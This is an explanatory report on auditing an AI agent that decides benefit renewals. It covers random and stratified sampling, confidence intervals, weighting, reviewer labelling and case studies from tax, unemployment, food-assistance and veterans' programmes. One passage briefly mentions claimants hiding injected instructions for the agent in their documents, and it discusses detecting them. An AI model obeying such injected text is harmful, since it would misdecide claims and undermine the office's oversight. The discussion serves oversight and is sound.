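An office learns little about unflagged decisions from the flagged ones. In the invented benefits office, 9,200 of the 10,000 renewals each month take effect without a flag, including any in which the agent confidently misread a payslip. To find out how many of these are wrong, officials have to read some of them, and should choose which ones at random. Staff who pick the files themselves may favour short ones or ones that look odd, and nobody can know how closely those resemble the rest.

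### Estimating the errors that nobody flagged

Suppose that reviewers find 200 errors in one month's 800 flagged renewals, and 12 in the 400 that the office drew at random from the others. Suppose also that every label is right, which is optimistic. The office can then estimate the month's errors in four steps:

- error rate in the random sample: 12 ÷ 400 = 3%
- estimated errors among the unflagged renewals: 3% × 9,200 = 276
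- estimated errors in all: 200 + 276 = 476
- share of all errors that the flags caught: 200 ÷ 476 = 42%

The flagged cases could not have shown this on their own. A quarter of them were wrong, but that figure would be the same whether the other 9,200 renewals contained no errors, in which case the flags caught every error, or 2,000, in which case they caught 9%. The office also can't apply the 25% to all 10,000 renewals, which would give 2,500 errors, because it chose the 800 flagged cases for being doubtful. Even the evidence that the flags work comes partly from the sample. The office needs the 3% error rate among unflagged renewals to know that flagged ones are about eight times as likely to be wrong.

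The sample costs more than it saves by catching errors. At 100 a review, it costs 40,000 a month, and finding 12 errors prevents at most 24,000 of harm, using the earlier figure of 2,000 each. About 264 other errors remain in force, and the office doesn't know whose cases they are in. The sample is worth the money only if the office acts on the estimate, for example by lowering the threshold or taking the agent off some kinds of case.

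### How precise the estimate is

Another draw of 400 renewals from the same month might have contained 8 errors or 17. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. One good method for proportions is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the error rate in the sample, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96, the interval is:

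(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 12 errors in 400 cases, this gives about 1.7% to 5.2%, or 159 to 476 errors among the 9,200 unflagged renewals. (The upper figure matches the estimate for all 10,000 by coincidence.) The flags therefore caught between 30% and 56% of the errors. That range is wide, but it rules out a claim that they catch nearly all errors.

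A simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 1.3% to 4.7% here, but it is unreliable when errors are few. If reviewers found no errors in the 400 files, it would give a range of 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that the other 8,800 files were certain to be correct too.

When a random sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives an approximate upper limit on the true error rate, with 95% confidence. This is called the *rule of three*. For 400 cases, the limit is 3 ÷ 400, or 0.75%. The rule works because, if the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in 400 random cases is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.75%. In the invented office, a sample with no errors would still be compatible with 69 errors a month.

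The size of the caseload hardly affects the interval. A sample of 400 would give almost the same interval for 920,000 renewals as for 9,200, so a national department doesn't need a sample a hundred times as large. But halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases. With 48 errors in 1,600 cases, the rate is still 3% and the interval is 2.3% to 4.0%. The invented office could reach 1,600 cases by combining four months of samples, as long as the agent, the rules and the mix of claimants stayed much the same.

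Monthly changes need similar caution. A rise from 12 errors in the May sample to 20 in June would be weak evidence that the agent was getting worse, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time if nothing had changed. The office should look into what the 20 errors have in common before drawing conclusions from their number.

### Small groups and unequal chances

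An overall error rate can hide a group that the agent serves badly. Suppose that 460 of the 9,200 unflagged renewals, or 5%, rely on foreign documents. A random sample of 400 will include about 20 of them. If the agent decided two of those 20 wrongly, the estimated error rate for the group is 10%, but the confidence interval runs from about 3% to 30%. The agent's error rate with foreign documents could therefore be the same as with other documents or ten times as high.

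The office can learn more by dividing the caseload into groups and drawing a set number of cases from each, which is called a *stratified sample*. It might draw 100 renewals with foreign documents and 300 others, for the same total cost. Suppose it finds 10 errors in the first group and 8 in the second.

| Documents | Unflagged renewals | Sampled | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
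| Foreign | 460 | 100 | 4.6 | 10 | 46 |
| Domestic only | 8,740 | 300 | 29.1 | 8 | 233 |

The interval for foreign documents is now about 5.5% to 17%, so the agent fairly clearly has a problem with them. The estimate for everyone else is now slightly less precise.

The weights are needed because the two groups had different chances of selection. Each weight is 1 divided by the chance of selection. A renewal with foreign documents had a 1 in 4.6 chance, so each one in the sample stands for 4.6 renewals. The weighted total is 279 errors. Without weights, 18 errors in 400 cases would suggest a rate of 4.5%, or 414 errors, because the sample deliberately over-represents difficult files.

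The same method combines the flagged cases with the original random sample. Officials review every flagged renewal, so each has a weight of 1, while each of the 400 sampled renewals has a weight of 23. The estimated total number of errors is 200 × 1 + 12 × 23 = 476, as before. An office that pooled its 1,200 reviews without weighting them would count 212 errors and report an error rate of 17.7%, when its best estimate is 4.8%. This weighting is called the Horvitz–Thompson method. It works only if every case has some chance of selection and the office knows that chance.

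### One selection for two purposes

If cases can have unequal chances of being reviewed, an office might not need separate flagged and random groups. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested this idea with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS audits roughly 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to report. To recover money, it also audits the returns that look most suspicious. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers, and the IRS has been under pressure to do fewer of them.

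The researchers used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a stand-in for all taxpayers. Each year, a program chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to "audit" and received the results a year later. It also had to estimate the average correction across all returns, including those it hadn't chosen. In the researchers' own method, the program groups returns by how much unreported tax it predicts and draws more heavily from the higher groups. It then weights each result by the inverse of that return's chance of selection.

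| Selection method | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits with little or no correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Purely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| More from high-risk groups, with weights | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

*Bias* here is how far the estimates were from the truth on average, and *spread* is their standard deviation, which measures how much they varied between trials. Auditing only the returns with the highest predicted amounts recovered the most money, but the program then estimated everyone else's tax with a model trained mostly on suspicious returns, so its estimates had little spread but were biased. Selecting about a tenth of the audits at random cut the bias to 6.1%.

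The weighted method recovered more than three times as much revenue as random selection and had almost no bias. The difference in revenue between it and the first method could be due to chance. However, the spread of its estimates was about 1.7 times that of a purely random sample, because returns with a small chance of selection get very large weights. The estimate for any one year could therefore be well off. If the invented office gave its most confident renewals only a 1 in 200 chance of selection, a single error found among them would add 200 errors to the estimate. Henderson and colleagues reduce this problem by setting a minimum chance of selection for each group.

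A benefits office could use the same approach and sample more heavily just above the flag threshold. But if the office rewarded the program only for recovering money, as in the IRS experiment, it would mostly find overpayments.

### Faults too rare for a sample

An agent can make the same mistake in every case of a certain kind, and if such cases are rare, a random sample may well miss them. Suppose the agent misreads payslips from one large employer, and this affects 0.2% of unflagged renewals, or about 18 claimants a month. The chance that a random sample of 400 unflagged renewals contains none of them is 0.998⁴⁰⁰, or about 45%.

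Even if the sample includes one, a reviewer may take it for an isolated mistake. The chance of seeing two or more, which might suggest a pattern, is only about 19%. Over three months, the chance of missing the fault falls to 9%, but by then it has affected about 55 people. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in a single month, the office would have to sample about 1,500 renewals.

More targeted checks are better at finding such faults. A reviewer who sees one misread payslip can search for every other renewal involving the same employer. The office can also test the agent on unusual payslips before they appear in real claims.

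The Government of Canada's guide recommends "occasional spot checks" on agents, to notice early if their work becomes less accurate or complete. It also advises departments to have human experts do some of an agent's tasks by hand and compare the results, which may show that either the agent or the staff need retraining. This seems most useful if the experts don't see the agent's answer first. The guide doesn't specify how many cases to check or how to choose them. A department could follow this advice by having a supervisor open a few files each Friday. It might find real faults that way, but it couldn't estimate an error rate from those files.

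Brian Peltier of the US Social Security Administration called for sampling in production to check whether an agent is doing what its agency expects and whether people are trying to manipulate it with injected instructions, according to MeriTalk. A random sample is much better suited to the first check. If five claimants a month hid instructions to the invented office's agent in their documents, there would be about an 80% chance that the sample included none of them. The office would need a tool that scans every document for such instructions.

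### Germany's legal duty to sample

German tax offices decide many income tax cases without a person, using a fixed rule program. A risk filter checks each return for signs of lost tax, such as a large change from the previous year. If it finds none, the computer can issue the tax assessment without any official having looked at the return. Section 88(5) of the German Fiscal Code, the *Abgabenordnung (AO)* (1976), has set minimum conditions for such systems since a reform in 2016:

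1. Random selection must give officials enough cases to examine in full.
2. Officials must check the points that the system flags.
3. Officials must be able to select cases for full examination themselves.
4. The authorities must regularly check whether the system is meeting its aims.

The first two match the invented office's sample and flags. The third would let an official who had spotted one misread payslip call in the employer's other files. The fourth depends heavily on the first, because the authorities can't tell what the filter misses unless someone checks cases it let through.

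The law doesn't specify how many random cases are enough. The German state of Rhineland-Palatinate set the share at 3%, then cut it to 2% from the 2018 tax year, in line with the other states. Its tax offices handle more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so 2% would be about 26,000, more than enough for a precise estimate.

The weakness was in how officials examined the cases. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the state's audit office, covers 488 randomly selected assessments that officials were supposed to have examined in full. The auditors found faults in 293 of them, or 60%. A fault could be a wrong assessment or a failure to look into a doubtful claim, so the share of wrong tax bills may be lower. On balance, the offices had set the tax more than €175,000 too low.

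Officials had made further enquiries in only one in five of the random cases. They often skipped even simple checks, such as verifying a taxpayer's stated distance to work. The auditors saw no difference in depth between these cases and ordinary ones, in which officials only have to deal with the points flagged. Nobody had precisely defined a full examination, and staff who spend most of their time clearing flags may well treat a random case the same way. The audit office asked for clear instructions to request the necessary documents, ignore minimum amounts and record the reasoning. It also wanted officials to stop accepting claims merely because they were "credible and plausible".

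The state's tax administration replied that officials had handled most of these cases before it trained them on the purpose of random selection, and that they were now correcting more returns. But the audit office was concerned about more than Rhineland-Palatinate, because the working groups that adjust the filter for the whole country rely mainly on random cases. If officials overlook errors in those cases, the filter will appear to miss fewer errors than it does.

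The same would be true of an agent. If the invented office's reviewers noticed only half of the errors in their sample, it would contain 24 errors rather than the 12 they found, and the unflagged renewals would contain about 552 errors instead of 276. That is well outside the 95% interval of 159 to 476, which accounts only for chance in which renewals were sampled.

Bavaria had similar problems. The Bavarian audit office's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2022* (Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, 2022), found that the data for checking the filter were still seriously flawed eleven years after the filter was introduced. Efforts to make officials more aware of the issue had failed. The auditors recommended considering special quality teams for random cases, which North Rhine-Westphalia already had.

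The Bavarian finance ministry rejected the teams, arguing that there was no evidence from across the states that they improved the work. The auditors replied that there could hardly be any, since only one state had tried them. The ministry instead chose training courses and a discussion at a conference of managers. According to Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), a follow-up on the dispute, the auditors now consider their concerns largely met. This is a little surprising, because the training sounds much like the efforts the auditors had said were failing, and the follow-up gives no figures on whether officials now examine random cases more thoroughly.

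The 2022 report also shows why officials' own choice of cases can't replace a random sample. Bavarian officials assign taxpayers to one of three risk classes, and the computer checks the lowest class less strictly. Across 507 units that handle employees' returns, the share of cases in the lowest class ranged from 0% to 62.5%. Of 88 taxpayers whose tax investigations had ended in 2019, only three were in the highest-risk class, and five were in the lowest.

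### Two American sampling programmes

US benefit programmes put much more work into each sampled case. In unemployment insurance, states draw random samples of claims every week, and independent investigators audit each one to see whether the state paid or denied it correctly. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sets the sample at 480 paid claims a year in most states and 360 in the ten smallest. The department's *UI Payment Integrity* puts the national total at about 24,000 cases. The department weights the results by the number of payments in each week, so a claim from a busy week counts for more.

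States also sample 150 denials of each of three kinds. The department's specimen report, for a placeholder state called ZZ, illustrates how imprecise such small samples are. For denials based on a claimant's past earnings, the rate of wrongful denials is 11.55%, plus or minus 5.95 percentage points. For those based on how the last job ended, it is 0.76%, plus or minus 1.48 points. The second interval extends below zero, which is impossible for an error rate. This typically happens when a simple formula is used on a sample with very few errors.

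The other programme covers SNAP, the food assistance once known as food stamps. According to FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, a 1977 law established its quality control system to diagnose problems, not to punish states. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Quality Control* explains that states review about 50,000 cases a year, and that the federal government reviews about half of them again and combines both sets of results to estimate each state's error rate. In the invented office, a second team could recheck half of the 400 sampled renewals.

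The federal sampling rule, eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling*, requires that every household subject to review have "an equal or known chance" of selection. It recommends taking every *k*th case from a list after a random start. The invented office could pick a random number from 1 to 23, start at that place on its list of unflagged renewals, and take every 23rd renewal after that. The rule also forbids reviewers to replace a selected household, so they can't swap a difficult case for an easy one.

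Both programmes report high error rates. *Improper payments rose to $183B in 2025* (Miller, 2026) gives a rate of 14.9% for unemployment insurance in the 2025 fiscal year, or about $5.6 billion. For SNAP, the rate was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026). These rates are shares of money, with underpayments and overpayments added together, so they aren't comparable with the invented office's 3%, which is a share of cases. They would be a useful baseline for a state checking whether an agent made fewer mistakes than its current system, provided the state kept measuring them in the same way.

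Caseworkers can't always avoid SNAP errors. *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), from APHSA, an association of state agencies, points out that reviewers interview households and verify facts independently, sometimes months later, with far more time than a caseworker has. They may find income that nobody had reported. An office that reviewed its agent this thoroughly would find errors that weren't the agent's fault, but it would also learn how many claimants were getting the wrong amount, which it couldn't learn from reviewers who saw only the agent's file.

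States also had a reason to want a low SNAP error rate, and the USDA Office of Inspector General found that states had weakened the quality control process by using outside consultants and review committees to reduce the errors reported. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP QC Update* gives extra scrutiny of error cases as an example of bias. A committee that re-examines only the cases in which a reviewer found an error can remove errors but not add any, so the error rate will fall even if everyone is honest.

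The government published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016 because the data were poor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*. The rate was 3.66% for 2014 and 6.30% for 2017. It is hard to know how much of the increase came from more errors and how much from more honest counting. States are now more tempted to undercount errors, because those with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5% to 15% of the cost of their SNAP benefits, in most cases from October 2027.

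The payment error rate also leaves out people whom a state wrongly turned away. States draw a separate sample of cases in which they denied, ended or suspended benefits. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) reports errors in 43.81% of these cases in the 2024 fiscal year, with state rates from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia. NCDHHS's *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2025) gives a preliminary national rate of 38.34% for 2025, based on state figures.

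Many of these errors are procedural, such as a late or unclear notice. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports an overall rate of 44.5% for 2023, with the decision itself inaccurate in 17% of cases. States face no penalty for wrongly denying or ending benefits, according to *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026). A state could therefore lower its payment error rate by turning away households with complicated incomes, including some that qualify.

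Some people are missing from both samples. The federal rule excludes households whose case closed because their certification period had expired, even if they still qualified but didn't complete the renewal in time. The invented office could easily make the same omission by sampling from a list of completed renewals, which would leave out any claimant whose award had lapsed while the agent was waiting for another document.

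## How reviewers label a decision as right or wrong

The invented office estimates that 276 unflagged renewals a month are wrong, based on only 12 files. Slightly stricter reviewers could have raised that estimate to 460. To interpret a count of labels, readers need to know what the reviewers were checking and how bad a decision had to be for them to call it wrong.

### What a label should record

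A dispute at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows why labeling decisions only "right" or "wrong" is too crude. The VA's inspector general checked a sample from about 47,300 disability decisions on painful scars. Military Times' *Errors in disability cases for 'painful scars' resulted in overpayment* (2026) reports the resulting estimates that 17,900 decisions (38%) had at least one error, but only 920 (about 2%) led to overpayments. The 38% includes every decision in which staff departed from the rules, whether or not the mistake cost money.

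The Veterans Benefits Administration, the part of VA that made the decisions, preferred a third figure. The inspectors had found 60 errors in 130 decisions, but it pointed out that only seven of those errors had led to improper payments. It said the seven were 5.4% of the sample but "only about 0.015 percent" of all decisions. It seems to have reached the lower figure by dividing seven by all 47,300 decisions, as if the inspectors had checked every one and found no other improper payments.

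A fuller label would let an office report each of these things separately. In the invented office, a reviewer who found the misread payslip described earlier might record the following:

| Part of the label | What the reviewer records | A four-weekly payslip read as monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the award right? | No, it is too high |
| Procedure | Did the agent take the required steps? | No, it didn't check the pay period |
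| Seriousness | How much harm does the error do? | About 40 a month until the next renewal |
| Direction | Who loses? | The office, and the claimant if she has to repay |
| Cause | Where did the error start? | In reading the payslip |
| Cannot tell | What does the file leave open? | Nothing, because the payslip shows the dates |

Reviewers need to record outcome and procedure separately because a faulty procedure can still produce the right award. If the agent skips the tax record but the payslips happen to be accurate, the claimant loses nothing. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a report for a federal body that advises US agencies on procedure, argues that reviewers should check reasoning as well as outcomes. An official who reaches the right decision for the wrong reasons may get the next case wrong. Checking the reasoning matters even more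 with an agent, which might make the same omission in thousands of files.

The office should also count errors against claimants separately from errors in their favour. If half of the wrong awards are 50 too high and the other half 50 too low, the average error is zero, although each of those claimants has the wrong amount.

The cause of an error matters most for preventing a repeat. In the scar cases, part of the problem was a medical questionnaire that didn't clearly define objective and subjective evidence, so blaming the staff who relied on it would have achieved little. An agent's error might likewise come from an out-of-date record in another system, or from the way the office wrote the rule. Ho, Marcus and Ray similarly point out that when support staff draft judges' decisions, reviewing only the judge may not reveal who made the mistake.

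Reviewers also need to be able to answer "cannot tell". Without that option, a reviewer with two conflicting payslips has to guess, and the guess looks like any other label. If ten of the 388 sampled renewals that the invented office counted as correct were really unclear, its error rate would be between 3% and 5.5%. A phone call to the employer might settle some of the unclear cases.

### Wrong, or only different

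Reviewers can agree on every fact in a file and still label the decision differently. For example, an agent might decide that a claimant doesn't share a household with a sister who sleeps on the sofa four nights a week. One reviewer may call this an error because she would have decided otherwise. Another may also disagree with the agent but label the decision correct, because a competent official could reasonably have decided either way.

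Suppose that 12 renewals in the invented office's sample of 400 fail the second test. In another eight, a reviewer would have decided differently, but the agent's outcome is defensible.

| What counts as an error | Errors in 400 | Error rate | Estimate for 9,200 unflagged renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasonable official could have decided this | 12 | 3% | 276 |
| A reviewer would have decided otherwise | 20 | 5% | 460 |

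The agent did the same work in both rows. An office that changed the test between May and June could report a sharp improvement or decline even if the decisions had not changed.

Ho, Marcus and Ray doubt that one standard suits every agency. A strict standard catches more mistakes, but officials may be unable to meet it, and it can replace their judgement with the reviewer's when reasonable people might differ. One compromise is to ask whether a court would overturn the decision. Officials are more likely to accept a standard that comes from outside the agency, and the agency may avoid some appeals. But courts in different regions can differ in strictness, and they often defer to an agency on the facts, so a reviewer who copied them would let some factual mistakes through. The report advises agencies to publish whichever standard they use and not to change how strictly they apply it.

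The law protects many judges' independence, which gives reviewers good reason to hesitate before second-guessing them. This common argument for leniency doesn't apply to agents, because they have no independence to protect. The invented office could therefore use three verdicts, "wrong", "defensible" and "correct", and report the first two separately. If reviewers often chose "defensible" in cases about shared households, that would suggest that someone with authority should clarify the rule.

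### The accuracy rate at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The experience of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals shows how many errors a lenient standard can miss. The Board hears cases from veterans who dispute VA's decisions on their benefits. Veterans who lose can appeal to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which often *remands* cases, or sends them back to the Board for more work.

In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme to measure accuracy and reduce remands. Staff attorneys checked randomly chosen draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before it went out.

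The Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5% to 10% of draft decisions for attorneys to review. Because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have been equally good to begin with, so comparing their outcomes tests whether the review worked. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison using nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. If the attorneys had been catching the errors that mattered to veterans and the court, fewer of the reviewed decisions should have led to appeals and remands. The review had no appreciable effect on either, and the estimates were precise, so a small sample can't explain the result.

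The Board reported that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate, and still cited 94% around the time of the study. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford institute where Ho is a senior fellow, explains that the Board counted errors in an extremely deferential way. When a veteran appealed a decision that the attorneys had called error-free, the court sent it back nearly three quarters of the time.

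Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme probably failed because of its design. The same team had to find errors and produce the accuracy rate, and every error it found lowered that rate. The Board had reported the rate to Congress, and such measures affected its funding. The 94% accuracy rate also supports their conclusion. Only about six in 100 reviewed drafts had a recorded error for the judge to correct, so the programme could hardly have changed the outcome of the other 94. David Ames, a co-author of the study who had run the review office, later called the rate an "essentially arbitrary number".

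The Board's measure once had the opposite fault. *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that it understated accuracy because it counted formatting errors. Excluding those errors from the measure was reasonable, but an agency may find it hard to stop there when each further exclusion makes its work look better.

### The later audit and the Board's response

Two decades later, *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), by GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, described a test that was still lenient. Reviewers looked only for "undebatable" errors, and most of the team's attorneys and their chief had to agree before a draft counted as wrong. In the 2022 fiscal year, they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer appeals system, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. From this, GAO estimated that the Board might have sent veterans up to 2,220 decisions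 with errors that year if judges had not corrected them.

The Board didn't track whether judges corrected them. A single official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the result. The Board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined, and it hadn't studied the causes of errors. Cases in which the Board decided something outside its powers made up about 20% of errors in 2020 and 2021 but only 4% in 2022. Officials didn't know why, so they could do little to make the improvement last.

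The Board accepted three of GAO's four recommendations, at least in principle. It rejected the fourth, a study of how consistent its judges are, arguing that judges must be independent and that the facts of each case differ. It also argued that remands are a poor measure of quality, because most come from agreements between the parties, without a judge's ruling, and the court reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals. GAO replied that it wanted to find out whether some judges had misunderstood the law, not to force them to agree. GAO's argument seems stronger, since a study would leave every judge free to decide as before.

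The Board says that more than one official now helps calculate the rate and that judges must answer each error memo in writing. GAO's *Board of Veterans Appeals* reports that judges rejected only 0.35% of the reviewers' feedback between October 2023 and April 2024. This suggests that the reviewers raise few false alarms, but few rejections are to be expected when the team reports only undebatable errors. The 0.35% figure also does not measure how many errors the reviewers miss. In an October 2024 update, GAO still listed all four recommendations as open and was waiting for documents to confirm the changes for three of them.

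### Appeals as a check on labels

An office's *reference standard* is the procedure whose verdict it treats as the right answer when it checks labels. Appeals are an attractive choice because someone outside the office decides them. The veterans' cases also show the limits of appeals, since a remand often doesn't mean the outcome was wrong.

*Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review* (Ridgway and Ames, 2018) reports the outcomes of 225 issues that the court sent back to the Board in early 2011. Veterans won only 32 of them (14%) on the evidence already in the file. They won another 60 with the help of new evidence, which the Board could not have weighed the first time. About four fifths of the court's remands were for inadequate explanation, and the Board can explain its decision better and still refuse the claim.

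The answer also depended on the judge. In fiscal year 2016, one of the court's judges sent back 60% of the issues before them and another only 26%. Ridgway and Ames conclude that the court should spend less effort on explanations and more on checking whether the Board got the facts right.

The figure of nearly three quarters is therefore a poor estimate of the share of "error-free" decisions that had the wrong outcome. The 14% figure is also imperfect, because the Board may have repeated some mistakes the second time. Neither problem changes the finding that the quality review programme failed to reduce remands, which was its purpose.

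People also choose whether to appeal, and many who receive too little lack the time or a lawyer to do so. Ho, Marcus and Ray cite a study that found errors about as common in unappealed cases as in all cases. In the invented office, counting only successful appeals would leave out most overpayments and probably the mistakes that affect its least confident claimants.

Appeals can still reveal errors that labels miss. MeriTalk reports that VA's accuracy in processing initial claims, a separate measure from the Board's, rose to 94.02%, its highest in two years. But in VA's appeals data, errors in collecting evidence rose from 66,000 in fiscal year 2021 to over 329,000 in 2026, according to KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*. Over the same period, VA expanded a tool that gathers and summarises medical records. VA says there is no evidence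 that the tool causes errors, and the totals would also rise if more veterans filed claims or asked for reviews. Both measures might be right, because a reviewer who checks whether a decision follows from the file won't notice a medical record that never reached it.

### Two reviewers and a third

An office can also check its reviewers against each other. Suppose that, for one month, two reviewers at the invented office separately label all 400 sampled renewals:

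| | Second reviewer: correct | Second reviewer: error |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: correct | 380 | 6 |
| First reviewer: error | 6 | 8 |

They agree on 388 files, or 97%. This sounds excellent, but nearly all the files are correct, so even two careless reviewers would usually agree. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement to expect if each reviewer had handed out the same number of error labels at random:

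kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each reviewer labels 14 files, or 3.5%, as errors and the other 96.5% as correct. By chance, both would label 0.965 × 0.965, or 93.1%, of the files as correct and 0.035 × 0.035, or 0.1%, as errors. Chance agreement is therefore about 93.2%, and kappa is (0.970 − 0.932) ÷ (1 − 0.932), or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than chance. Both reviewers label only eight of the same files as errors, out of 20 that at least one of them labels as errors.

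Kappa depends on how common errors are, so the office shouldn't compare its value for the random sample with its value for flagged cases. If each reviewer labelled a quarter of the flagged renewals as wrong, the same 97% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.92. Kappa also doesn't show which reviewer is stricter. If the first reviewer had found the error in all 12 disputed files, kappa would still be about 0.56, although she would have found 20 errors and her colleague only eight.

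The office should therefore also compare how many errors each reviewer finds. If it assigns files at random, a large and lasting gap probably comes from the reviewers. Ho, Marcus and Ray mention a large gap between two judges in the same Social Security hearing office, one of whom granted 89% of disability claims and the other 19%.

Comparing labels is useful only if the reviewers work independently. Ideally each reviewer decides the case before seeing the other's label, the agent's outcome or its confidence score, since any of these could sway her. This is called *blind* labelling. But she can't judge the agent's procedure without seeing what it did, so the office can have her first record what the outcome should be, then open the agent's log and label the procedure and the cause. This takes longer than checking the agent's answer, so an office might do it for the random sample and not for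 all 800 flagged cases.

A third, more senior official can then settle the 12 disagreements, a step called *adjudication*. In the invented office, she decides that four of them are errors. Together with the eight errors that both reviewers found, these make up the 12 errors used throughout. The other eight disagreements are over the defensible decisions described above.

Adjudication does not cover the 380 files that both reviewers called correct, and some of these may be wrong. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. For example, two of the German tax officials described earlier would often have agreed, since both accepted claims because they sounded plausible.

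A second review can also be one-sided if it checks only the decisions labeled as errors. In a report reposted by GovForum (2026), VA's inspector general describes how the department checks the quality reviews of its benefit decisions. If a specialist finds an error, a second specialist confirms it. The inspector general found that this process was not adequate to identify errors the first specialist had missed. Like the committees that re-examined food-stamp errors, it is much better at removing errors from the count than at adding them. An office that can't have two people read every file should give the second reader a random selection of files labeled "error" and files labeled "correct".

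### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

If the office knows how often its labels are wrong, it can correct the estimated error rate. Suppose that, even after adjudication, its labels catch 70% of errors and wrongly mark 0.5% of correct decisions as errors. The observed error rate is then a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × 0.70 + (1 − true rate) × 0.005

Solving for the true rate gives:

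true rate = (observed rate − 0.005) ÷ (0.70 − 0.005)

An observed error rate of 3% implies a true rate of 0.025 ÷ 0.695, or about 3.6%. About 14 of the 400 sampled renewals are therefore wrong. Reviewers identify ten of these and miss four, and they also label two correct renewals as wrong. The estimate for the 9,200 unflagged renewals rises from 276 errors to about 331.

The same formula can also lower the estimate. If reviewers wrongly marked 2% of correct decisions as errors, an observed error rate of 3% would mean a true rate of only about 1.5%, and most of the reported errors would be false alarms. When real errors are rare, there are so many correct files that even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than real errors. This is a good reason to have someone confirm reported errors, as VA does, as long as someone also looks for missed ones.

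The correction also makes the estimate less precise. The 95% confidence interval for 12 errors in 400 files was about 1.7% to 5.2%. After the correction it is about 1.8% to 6.7%, and that still assumes the 70% and the 0.5% are exact.

An office has to estimate both figures, either by mixing files whose right answers it already knows into reviewers' work or by having an expert panel redo a random selection of labels with more time and evidence. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% means only two mistakes in 400 correct files, so a small test would measure it badly. The test files also have to be as hard as real ones. Reviewers who catch every planted arithmetic mistake may still overlook a missing source of income, and the office would then correct its estimate by too little.

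### Setting thresholds and acceptance tests

An office needs labels to set the threshold for sending decisions to review, and the result depends on which errors it counts. At the invented office, a review is worthwhile when the chance of a harmful error exceeds about 7%. If it had the scar cases, counting the 60 errors in 130 decisions would suggest a rate of 46%, and the office would review every file. Counting only the seven improper payments would suggest 5.4%, and it would review none. The office would do best to weight each error by its seriousness. It also needs labels from both sides of the threshold, which is another use for the random sample.

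Labels also help an office decide whether an agent is good enough to launch. Boban (2025), in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework from a network of UK government testers, advises teams to write down their targets at the planning stage. In one of its examples, a model passes because it is 92% accurate against a target of 90%. A 90% target would be a poor choice for the invented office, because it would allow 1,000 wrong renewals a month. The agent's estimated error rate across all 10,000 renewals is 4.8%, so it would pass easily. A better target would depend on how much harm the errors do and how many mistakes staff made before the office used the agent.

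The labelling standard can decide whether an agent passes such a test. If the office required unflagged decisions to be 96% accurate, its agent would pass with 12 errors in 400 and fail with 20. A supplier would have every reason to argue that the eight defensible decisions were correct, so the office should settle how to label such decisions before anyone sees the results. It should also decide how confident it wants to be that the agent meets the target. Twelve errors in 400 is an accuracy of 97%, but the confidence interval includes error rates above 5%, so the sample doesn't firmly establish that the agent is at least 96% accurate.

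Boban also suggests monitoring how often people override an AI system, and warns that a high rate may reflect either poor decisions or a lack of trust. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because reviewers who barely read the files will rarely override a decision. The override rate is therefore a poor substitute for an error rate based on careful labels.

### Retraining on reviewed cases

An office can use its labels to retrain the agent, or to train a separate model that predicts which decisions are wrong. But the reviewed cases are unlike the rest. Of the invented office's 1,200 reviewed renewals, 17.7% had errors, compared with an estimated 4.8% of all renewals. A model trained on those 1,200 without correcting for this difference would predict errors far too often.

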